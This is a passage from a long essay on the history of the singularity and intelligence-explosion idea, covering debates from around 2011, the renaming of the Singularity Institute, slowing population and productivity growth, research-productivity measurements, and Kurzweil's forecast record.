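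A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks had suggested a useful way to test Good's argument, which was to replace the machine with a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Chalmers doubted that it would, because a teacher who is 10% better may not train others to be 10% better, and human brains limit what anyone can learn. Similar doubts could apply to AI design, and only evidence about how AI design works could remove them.

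In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam later worked through a case in which the thesis fails. It assumes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of the intelligence wanted. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and no successor would ever be more than twice as intelligent as the original AI. The result depends on the assumed square relationship, which Naam supported with an analogy to hard computing problems but no measurements of AI research.

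### Whether anyone would notice an explosion

In his commentary on Chalmers, Hutter asked who would be able to observe an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds, with ordinary humans watching from outside. If the computers running the minds doubled in speed, the minds and their virtual surroundings would speed up together, so the minds would notice no change in their own lives. If they could see the outside world, though, it would appear to slow down.

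The human observers would see the software society speed up. They could record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. The society would also have good reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Eventually, humans might be able to measure only broad physical properties of the machines and be unable to tell whether anything intelligent was happening inside.

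Hutter also questioned whether intelligence could grow without limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no amount of intelligence can improve on. Chess has one too, although no computer can calculate it in practice. Hutter favoured a formal measure that averages a system's performance over all possible environments and has a maximum score. Changing the scale can make a small gain look like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect play. If a researcher reports 1/(1 − I) instead, the scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, and they grow without limit as the program approaches perfect play.

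Chalmers was more optimistic that a singularity could be observed. He expected some processes not to speed up, so the software minds could compare themselves with those. He also thought better algorithms would change what the minds could do as well as how fast they did it. He had also proposed replacing general intelligence with specific abilities, such as programming or scientific research. That makes the claim easier to test, but researchers would still need to show that gains in one ability carry over to the others. Hutter doubted that humans were already close to the maximum on his measure of intelligence, but he could not rule it out.

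### Whether the research gets harder

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that the software would have to come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought brain science was far from that understanding and would have to speed up enormously to reach it by 2045.

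They expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they wrote that the brain was becoming harder to understand as scientists learned more about it, because closer study kept revealing more variation. They thought duplicating a brain would not avoid this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounted their comparison to simulating a bird in flight, which requires knowing how the parts work together as well as having a diagram of the anatomy.

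Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate, based on Moore's law, that working out the interactions among 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years. Koch also saw a way around this if the brain, like an electronic circuit, consists of modules that scientists can study separately. To illustrate, a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, but grouping them into 100 modules of ten would reduce the total to 9,450, with 4,500 pairs of parts within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules.

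Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen did not appear to have read his book. He mainly answered that the genome contains the brain's basic design but holds only about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. He also argued that software was improving quickly, and cited a production planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

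The genome figure is a good reply to the claim that every part of the brain needs its own explanation. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, so the figure does not show how long the research would take. The planning example is also limited, because it measures progress on only one well-defined problem. Allen and Greaves, however, gave too little weight to the possibility of building AI without first understanding the brain. *The Year Was 2011* recounts that Andrew Ng and other researchers at Google were already pursuing this approach, expecting large neural networks to find patterns on their own given enough data and computing power.

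The disagreement continued in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume of essays and commentaries edited by Amnon Eden and three others. The philosopher Thorstad later cited it, along with the journal issue on Chalmers, as part of the academic literature on the singularity. One contributor, the physicist Theodore Modis, argued that Kurzweil's exponentials were the early parts of S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than on an exponential, a difference too small to detect in rough historical data. Kurzweil could reply that new technologies repeatedly replaced old ones in his computing chart, but we can't tell from past replacements when, or whether, the next one will come.

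These debates clarified the arguments but did not produce a tested model of an intelligence explosion. Testing one would require data on improvements in AI and on how much research went into each. Allen and Kurzweil had no such data, nor did Solomonoff before them, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis remained an assumption. In 2013, Yudkowsky published a report on the returns to research on improving AI.

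## 2012 to 2022: how public talk of the singularity declined

Earlier that year, the institute that published Yudkowsky's report had removed the word "singularity" from its name. Others were giving up the word too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a movement of believers in the singularity that strongly influenced how technical experts think about AI, then fell out of fashion. In 2023, Axios reported the idea's return in *The singularity is here, again*.

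### What the counts show

There seems to be no good published series that counts the word "singularity" in books, newspapers or web searches over these years. A useful count would be hard to make because the word is also a term in mathematics and physics, and was part of the name of a business that sold courses, so a raw total would include many uses unrelated to predictions about AI. Newer terms such as "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, are no easier to count, since "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns. We know that particular people and organisations stopped using the word "singularity", but not how much less often the public used it.

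The best data are about AI in general rather than the singularity. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016. (Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion.) From more than 3 million articles, they extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three paid online workers judged whether it was really about AI and how optimistic it was, and selected from a fixed list any hopes and concerns it expressed.

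The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of people losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level.

That last result rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern. Requiring two ticks would have removed these false positives but missed 41% of the real cases. Such errors add noise, but they would not easily produce a threefold rise unless the workers read old and new articles differently. Fast and Horvitz also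 trained a program on the rated paragraphs and applied it to Reddit comments about AI, where the fear of losing control grew in a similar way from 2010 to 2015.

Two categories on the list named the singularity, one for benefits such as immortality and the other for harms such as machines replacing or killing people. In discussing their results, Fast and Horvitz describe clear rises and falls in several hopes and concerns but mention no trend in either of these two. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because the workers were looking for the idea of the singularity, whether or not the journalist used the word, and the search missed any paragraph about it that contained none of the three search terms. The data also stop less than halfway through the decade.

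Still, the study rules out a general loss of interest in AI as the reason people stopped using the word "singularity", because interest in AI was growing quickly while the singularity's best-known institutions were changing owners and names.

### The Singularity Institute sells its name

By September 2012, the Singularity Institute was asking its supporters to suggest a new name. *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explained why. A potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether the people at the institute were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied by criticizing Kurzweil's curves, although the summary did not mention them.

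The institute's staff used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, and they tended to have no firm view on whether Moore's law would continue. According to the post, the word had their meaning, or Vinge's, until the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book led most people to associate it with accelerating change. The post mentions a friend in Britain who never used the word when discussing AI risk, because people he knew thought the accelerating-change version "a bit mental". In the comments, one supporter said a distinguished academic had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another pointed out that the name also attracted clever people who enjoyed thinking about the far future.

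The post said a change within the next year was very unlikely. But on 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, said that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute was founded to study self-improving AI. He planned to use the money to expand technical research and was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

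On 30 January 2013, the Singularity Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Its official reason was to avoid confusion with Singularity University. A commenter on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* reported that almost everyone outside the two organisations mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. But MIRI also mentioned market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute had to change its name in 2013 because of the sale, and the earlier post shows that some of its staff already wanted to. The organisation most committed to Good's idea had dropped the word "singularity" from its name without changing its mission.

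Singularity University kept the word, but *The Singularity Wars*, an essay written soon after the renaming, complained that the university mostly taught people about the next generation of technology and spent little time on the transformation Kurzweil had predicted for the 2040s. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly said that the university used the word to mean little more than the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. One commenter on *The Singularity Wars* thought its criticism unfair, because the university aimed to help people contribute to the accelerating change that Kurzweil described. The essay cited graduates who said they had been "at Singularity last week", and concluded that it was time to stop using the word.

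The same essay describes an earlier case, in which software companies avoided the term "artificial intelligence" after funding and interest in AI collapsed around 1990. The author had worked at a start-up whose two founders had both trained in computer science or AI, and nobody there used the phrase even in private. The work continued under other names. It is therefore risky to judge how many people hold an idea by how often they use the word for it.

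The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling rejected both the word and the idea. Twenty years after Vinge's talk to the NASA symposium, he wrote for Edge (2013) that the singularity had "lost its conceptual teeth". He argued that computer hardware was not racing out of control, that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and that no powerful group had a reason to want a singularity. Kurzweil had just taken an engineering job at Google, but Sterling thought a commercial company would never pay for the end of the human era. Vinge had predicted that if no singularity came, there would be more new technology than people could properly absorb, and Sterling thought this was happening.

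Sterling's point about hardware counts against accelerating change. His point about self-awareness does little to weaken Good's argument, which requires only that a machine be good at designing machines. The commercial argument has held up worst. *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony* observed in 2026 that every major American AI company now has the explicit goal of using AI to speed up AI development.

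### The association with religion and immortality

In the debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, George Dvorsky, a writer for the website io9, and Ramez Naam agreed that people should stop using the word "singularity", though they disagreed about how quickly machines might improve themselves. Dvorsky was convinced that machine superintelligence would eventually arrive, while Naam thought it possible but much further off than enthusiasts believed.

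Naam objected that the word "singularity" implied a leap to infinity, which nobody was really predicting. He added that people used the word for different things without noticing, and that it had acquired a religious air because enthusiasts offered it as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. Dvorsky replied that he understood it as an event horizon, but admitted that it had picked up so many other meanings that dismissing the singularity had become fashionable. He also thought the word described only what people did not know about the future, and he preferred "intelligence explosion".

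This is good evidence of why two informed people wanted a different word, but it doesn't explain the timing of the decline. Horgan compared the Singularity Summit to a revival meeting when it was still filling its halls, and some of the critics whom Fisher and Severini cite for accusing Kurzweil of religious argument were writing as early as 2005. If the association with religion had been enough to put people off, the idea should never have become so popular.

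The association probably mattered more to academics who hoped for grants and the respect of colleagues, and to organisations trying to recruit them, than to a programmer who spent a weekend at the Summit. Fisher and Severini report that some writers who expected AI to transform society saw the mysticism of Kurzweil's account as a reason to distance themselves from the movement's language. Embarrassment therefore explains the behaviour of specialists better than that of the general public.

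Both evidence and concern for his reputation led the podcaster to stop talking about the singularity. He had been an enthusiast since the 1990s and started his show in late 2006. In early 2007 a guest introduced him to the theory that oil production had peaked and industrial society would soon collapse. Kurzweil did not expect AI to match human intelligence until the late 2020s, and the podcaster could not believe that research would continue for another twenty years as fuel ran short. The 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm his doubts, and he soon stopped raising the subject with his guests. By then the word "singularity" also suggested uploaded minds and simulated paradises, and he feared that using it would damage his reputation among people who expected collapse.

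He changed his mind about the future roughly four years before the institutions changed their names, in response to an argument about oil that had nothing to do with computers. He became embarrassed only afterwards. This is a single case, recalled almost two decades later, but it suggests that people left at different times and for different reasons.

### Risk, jobs and working products

Another explanation is that the public discussion moved on to the dangers of AI, both distant and immediate. The New York Times data support part of this. Fast and Horvitz found a sharp recent rise in articles that feared losing control of AI or expected it to harm people's work, while the hope that it would make work easier became less common. A 2014 article in their sample reported scientists' fears that AI could permanently displace workers, put robots on the battlefield and make mass surveillance easier,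 none of which requires a singularity.

The growing fear of losing control, however, is evidence that part of the singularity idea was spreading, because believers in an intelligence explosion had warned about that danger. The rise in ethical concerns is also ambiguous. Fast and Horvitz attribute it partly to worries about human survival, and their example is a 2015 article about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The rise therefore cannot be used to measure concern about present harms such as biased software.

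Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, before the singularity appeared on the cover of TIME and while the Summit was still drawing large audiences. Attention to both grew for about three years, which is another reason to doubt that AI simply replaced the singularity as a topic.

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, gave journalists something else to write about. Fast and Horvitz examined the subject keywords the newspaper attached to its articles and listed those that occurred with AI unusually often in each period. The table gives some examples.

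| Period | Keywords strongly associated with AI |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | space weapons, speech, automation |
| 1990–1994 | science fiction, translation, supercomputers |
| 1995–1999 | chess, Mars, computer games |
| 2000–2004 | nanotechnology, longevity, drones |
| 2005–2009 | voice recognition systems, search engines, GPS |
| 2010–2015 | driverless vehicles, computer vision, start-ups, doomsday |

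Nanotechnology and longevity, two of Kurzweil's favourite subjects, appear in the keyword list for the years just before his book but in none of the later lists. Most of the later keywords refer to products and the companies that made them. The evidence is thin, because Fast and Horvitz published only a sample of keywords, some of which applied to as few as two AI articles. The later keywords also include "doomsday", which shows that talk of catastrophe had not gone away.

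Deep learning's success may have done little for the singularity's reputation because each of the new systems did only one job. Complaints that AI was failing to make progress had become less common since peaking in 1988, despite a slight recent rise. But Naam pointed out that most work in AI had nothing to do with minds capable of general reasoning. Someone could therefore be impressed by a program that recognised faces without seeing it as a step towards a machine that designs machines. This explanation is plausible and fits the dates better than embarrassment does, but none of the people quoted here gave it as a reason for dropping the word "singularity".

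Some people had stopped believing the prediction because of slow productivity growth and smaller gains in computing, which is a different matter from fashion.

### Whether the idea only changed its name

The most influential book on machine intelligence in this decade was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It opens with the pattern of jumps in growth that Hanson had described, but Bostrom says he places little weight on that pattern. He explains that the book is not about technological acceleration, exponential growth or the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under "the singularity".

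Bostrom's word "miscellaneous" is a complaint about vagueness, and Fisher and Severini list the second page of his book among the works that accuse Kurzweil of religious argument. Bostrom therefore seems to have had the same two objections to the term "singularity" as Naam.

Many readers thought Bostrom had changed the vocabulary more than the subject. *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) identified the singularity as the book's back story. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) spoke in a lecture of a "revival" of the notion of artificial superintelligence, which he traced to Turing and Good. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, connected the book to ideas he had met two decades earlier, when he joined a movement that expected accelerating technology to lead to the singularity. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) credited Kurzweil with making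 the idea popular and Bostrom with making it respectable. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) treated "superintelligence", "the singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms.

Superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human. AGI is a system that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. A third term, transformative AI, means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. None of these definitions requires technological progress to keep speeding up, so people could use the new terms without seeming to endorse Kurzweil's curves.

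The change of vocabulary therefore affected Yudkowsky's three schools differently. It weakened accelerating change the most. Bostrom declined to build on that idea, and the Singularity Institute had already told its supporters that an intelligence explosion did not depend on it. The event horizon also lost favor, at least with Dvorsky, who wanted terms that described what might happen. People continued to discuss the intelligence explosion under its original name. Bostrom compared humanity facing one to small children playing with a bomb, and Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates praised his book. According to Quillette, it did more than any other book to make people take AI safety seriously.

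The view that the idea never declined is therefore largely right about the intelligence explosion, but wrong about Kurzweil's smooth curves and the dates he derived from them, which the new terms no longer implied. Kurzweil himself kept both the word "singularity" and his date. Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* notes that in 2019 he still predicted that people would merge with computers by 2045.

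Fisher and Severini argue that writers who dropped the movement's language may have kept its assumptions about the direction of history, and they use Bostrom's book as an example. His opening paragraph gives them some support, because he begins with the history of growth even though he puts little weight on it. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any historical trend, so it would still need an answer even if they were right about Bostrom.

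Some evidence suggests that talk of AGI, the newer term, also declined. In the 2020 Mind Matters conversation, the computer engineer Robert Marks said that AGI had been a very hot topic a few years earlier but that people now said little about it. If people had simply replaced the term "singularity" with "AGI", talk of AGI should have stayed strong. But Marks gave no figures, and he directs a centre that promotes the view that machines cannot equal human creativity, so he may have been more likely to notice a decline that he welcomed.

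Changing the word had made the subject easier to discuss in universities, but critics still called the prediction a matter of faith. In the same conversation, the technology writer George Gilder called the dream of machines that design ever better machines "a religion of the nerds". In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) criticised the idea of AGI but kept the older name for the belief. He accused its supporters of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they defend modest claims about particular advances in AI when challenged, then return to a bold one about the end of history.

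## The slow growth of 1970 to 2020 and what it did to the prediction

While people were giving up the word "singularity", the evidence for accelerating change also weakened. World population growth and American productivity growth slowed, and processor clock speeds almost stopped rising. The earlier trend in each had supported some version of the prediction.

### How population left the curve

The formula that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 gives a world population of about 27 billion for 2020, when the real total was about 7.8 billion. For 2023 it gives 47 billion, while *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) puts the real figure at 8.06 billion.

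The date when population departed from the prediction depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under von Foerster's formula, the rate should have kept rising, to about 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Yet *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found that the total population in 1994 was still above the formula's prediction. These findings can both be true because the formula gives a growth rate of only 1.7% for 1968. Population was growing faster than predicted in the 1960s, and the total took decades to fall below the predicted level. Yakovenko, who fitted a new hyperbola to the data, sees a clear departure only after 2000.

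He also doubts that a single hyperbola fits all of history. In his data, population followed a much slower curve until about 1700, when its growth in people per year roughly quadrupled. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster's law described only about three centuries of growth, which makes its failure less surprising.

Alexander attributes the break to the loss of one link in the feedback loop between people and inventions, an idea he credits mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the twentieth century, couples began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Extra wealth went into higher incomes and machines instead of more people, and Alexander points out that machines like tractors can't invent things. Societies could still turn wealth into researchers by sending more people to college, but this was much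 less effective.

Alexander applies the same explanation to the economy. The time world output took to double had been shrinking for thousands of years, on a path that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking. He calls parts of the essay "very speculative", and for income per person he had to leave out the periods when incomes fell. But Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reached a similar conclusion from economic theory. He argued that models in which the economy produces its own technology, together with the fall in birth rates, can explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies.

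### Roodman's model

Roodman fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the equation, a larger economy can grow faster, and chance events such as plagues and wars push output up or down. The equation's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

He did not take this as a forecast. He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date, simulating many possible paths, and comparing them with what happened next. The model underestimated the speed of the Industrial Revolution, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. It also missed the recent slowdown. The four data points since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations, and the fitted model implies growth of about 7% for 2020, whereas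 the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s.

Roodman still thought the equation deserved attention, because something like it follows from ordinary economic theory. He described an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so all four triple and output reaches 36. After one more generation, output is 1,764. If technology stays fixed, the same economy produces 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

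The economist Robert Solow avoided the explosion in his influential model of growth by letting technology improve at a fixed rate that did not depend on output. This assumption matches the steady growth of rich countries, but it leaves out that richer societies spend more on research. Roodman's example assumes that output turns into more workers, which is the link Alexander thinks broke, and it ignores natural resources. When Roodman added resources that production uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

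He could not tell whether the slowdown was permanent or a pause of a century or so. Some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of invention, but a few cases give little basis for predicting another.

### American productivity and the stagnation debate

Thiel's complaint about stagnation at the 2011 Singularity Summit was part of a wider argument. A definition by the writer Jason Crawford, which LessWrong quotes, says that scientific, technological and economic progress has slowed significantly since about 1970. Its best-known supporters among economists are Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon gave roughly these rates for total factor productivity, the usual proxy for technology:

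| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

The recovery after 1994 came as businesses adopted the internet and much cheaper computers. It lasted about a decade and did not bring growth back to its earlier rate, even though computing kept improving.

Gordon's explanation is that the century after 1870 was exceptional. Electric power, running water, the combustion engine and near-instant communication changed almost every part of life, and each change could happen only once. A city that has replaced its horses with motor vehicles cannot gain as much from better vehicles. Cowen also thought the easiest gains had gone, but he expected a recovery. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the debate, quotes the subtitle of his book, which says that America "ate all the low-hanging fruit" and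 would eventually feel better. Both men were explaining the same slowdown and disagreed about what would follow it, so the productivity figures alone cannot show which of them was right.

Others reply that the slowdown is partly a measurement error. Statisticians struggle to value free services such as online maps, or a phone that does more than last year's for the same price. They surely miss some of this value, but they also missed much of the value of antibiotics and electric light, so mismeasurement would create a false slowdown only if the part they miss had grown. If productivity had kept growing at 1.9% a year after 1970, output in 1994 would have been over a third higher than the official figure, and free online services were still rare then. Mismeasurement could explain some of the slowdown, but probably not most of it.

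### Clock speeds and the price of computing

Computing was Kurzweil's best evidence, and its record was mixed. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose 760-fold in 26 years, from about 5 million for Intel's 8086 in 1978 to 3.8 billion for the fastest Pentium 4 in 2004. Over the next 16 years it rose only 40%, to the 5.3 billion that Intel's fastest desktop chips reached for short periods in 2020.

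The cause was heat. Smaller transistors had once needed less voltage, so designers could make them switch faster without overheating the chip. By the early 2000s, designers could not lower the voltage much further because the transistors leaked too much current. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip, but used them to build several processors side by side. Graphics chips took this further, with thousands of simple units that work in parallel, and neural networks run well on them.

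The change weakens the speed argument, in which the same AI researchers think twice as fast after every doubling. Twice as many processors can run twice as many AI researchers, or finish work sooner if it can be split into separate parts, but they do not speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Other measures slowed as well. By the early 2020s, the fastest supercomputer had about a tenth of the power that the trend of 1993 to 2013 implied. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. A graphics card that Nvidia launched that year for $699 performed about 3 × 10^13 per second, less than 1/200 of what he had expected per dollar. Using less precise arithmetic, which is often good enough for neural networks, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Computing was still getting cheaper at a rate that would be unusual in any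 other industry, but Kurzweil's date of 2045 required its doublings to speed up, and they were not speeding up.

### More researchers for the same progress

The critics and defenders of the singularity around 2011 had argued about whether research gets harder without measuring it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supplied measurements. They treated growth as the product of two things:

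growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is spending on research divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. Using spending counts equipment as well as people, and dividing by the wage keeps higher salaries from being counted as more research.

Moore's law is the clearest case because the growth rate hardly changed, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years.

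"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort in the American economy as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because economic growth also slowed. The paper also found falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

These results contradict the assumption in Solomonoff's 1985 model that doubling the research community doubles the rate at which computing improves. A community 18 times as large should have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but they improved at about the same rate as before.

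Exponential growth can continue despite falling research productivity if research effort rises fast enough to compensate, as Bloom and colleagues stressed in an earlier version of the paper. The chip industry managed this for more than four decades. Countries may find it harder, because the share of their people who do research cannot keep rising forever and their populations are no longer growing quickly.

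The method counts every reason progress might take more effort, including duplicated work, regulation and poor management, as ideas getting harder to find. This weakness matters for AI because, if bad organisation caused some of the extra effort, machine researchers might not have the same problem.

### How Kurzweil's forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed specific forecasts for 2009 and 2019 that outsiders could check. *Assessing Kurzweil* split the 2009 list into 172 statements, which nine volunteers from LessWrong and a Reddit forum on the future rated on a five-point scale from true to false. The ratings were split roughly evenly between true and false, which the organiser considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

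The 2019 list did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the ratings that 34 volunteers gave to 105 statements.

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected that phone calls would routinely use three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and that a virtual environment people could touch would be widely available. One wrong idea about virtual reality could make several predictions false, so the percentages exaggerate the number of separate mistakes.

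Volunteers and forecasters can also disagree about what a sentence meant. According to a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, misunderstandings would tend to lower his score, because a randomly chosen forecast is usually false. Vague forecasts could move the score in either direction, depending on how strictly the volunteer reads them. Even so, a list in which two thirds of the statements were at least weakly false is poor evidence that smooth curves can predict when particular inventions will arrive. The list does not test his forecasts for 2029 or 2045.

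### Diminishing returns and the intelligence explosion

During the same years, several sceptics argued that an intelligence explosion would run into diminishing returns. In his debate with Dvorsky, Naam pointed to problems for which exponentially more computing power brings only roughly linear progress. His real-world example was "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), which describes how drug development has become exponentially slower and more costly.

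Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but thought runaway improvement unlikely. He thought one of the best reasons for doubt was that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come slowly, from people rather than from speech recognisers. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, when the most successful systems could not do research or write software, but it does not show that a machine able to program would have the same limitation.

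In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Christiano replied in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Felten's claim holds for the years since 1950 but not for the longer record Christiano described.

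Felten's second post for CITP used chess to make a better argument. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, while the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line. If designing intelligent machines is similar, the speed of improvement might depend on the logarithm of intelligence. Raising intelligence from 1,000 to 2,000 units would then make progress only 10% faster, and there would be no explosion. He admitted that nobody knew whether machine design works like this, but thought those who predicted an explosion had to show that it does not.

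Felten's result depends on his choice of scale, because the chess programs' odds of winning grew exponentially over the same years. He would need to show that rating points are the better guide to how much a more capable designer speeds up design, and he can't show that from chess, because no chess program designs its successor.

Another argument is that if human thought were the main obstacle to progress, one might expect computers to have helped the economy more. They have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, and they have taken over more and more of the calculation in science and engineering. Yet world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The economy doubled about three times between 1960 and 2020, and this seems to be the first time that growth was slower after three doublings than before them. Many technologies also have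 little room left for improvement. Large electric motors, for example, already turn around 90% of their energy into motion.

That expectation is too simple, because arithmetic was only one part of a researcher's job. Machines took over a few tasks, but people still had to do the rest, which limited how fast research could go. The argument does show that enormous gains in one mental ability can coexist with slower growth overall.

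*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, answers the claim that hard problems must keep AI weak. It makes several separate points:

- Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famous example, yet a computer has found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.
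- Two systems can face the same steep rise in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed. Naam's calculation also gave the AI a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a real system could obtain more.
- A modest advantage can decide a contest. Gwern compared the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen's peak of about 2882. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game, and about a 99.8% chance of winning a match of five.
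- Diminishing returns did not stop human intelligence from changing the world. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the last, but only one of the two species has been to the moon.

Gwern shows that "the effects will be small" does not follow from "the problems are hard". He adds that an intelligence explosion could level off and still leave machines far more capable than people, so Naam and Walsh could be right that returns diminish but still overestimate how much this would limit the result. However, his examples give little indication of timing. A large final advantage could take months or a century to build up, and his chess match measures only who wins, so it can't show how fast the winner improves.

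### What human research can show about machine research

The slow growth from 1970 to 2020 was direct evidence against the strong claim of accelerating change, that technology as a whole speeds up along a smooth and predictable curve. It did not directly test Good's feedback loop, because people still did the research.

In Alexander's account, an economy that cannot turn money into researchers should grow slowly. AI could restore that link, since money would buy computers, the computers would run AI researchers, and their discoveries would earn more money. He expected something else to limit growth eventually, but thought things could become very strange first. His account gives a coherent reason to expect acceleration after a long period without it. But the slowdown does not confirm it, because Gordon's explanation fits the same figures and gives no reason to expect a recovery.

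The measurements by Bloom and colleagues are more useful because they can be used in the speed argument. If the number of researchers working on Moore's law grew 18-fold over 43 years, each two-year doubling took about 14% more research than the last. Suppose that AI researchers double in speed each time the transistor count doubles, and that the first doubling takes two years. The second then takes about 1.14 years and the third about 0.65. All the doublings together take 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if each needed the same amount of research. Even a large fall in research productivity barely delays the explosion, because each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast but adds only about 14% to the research needed for the next one.

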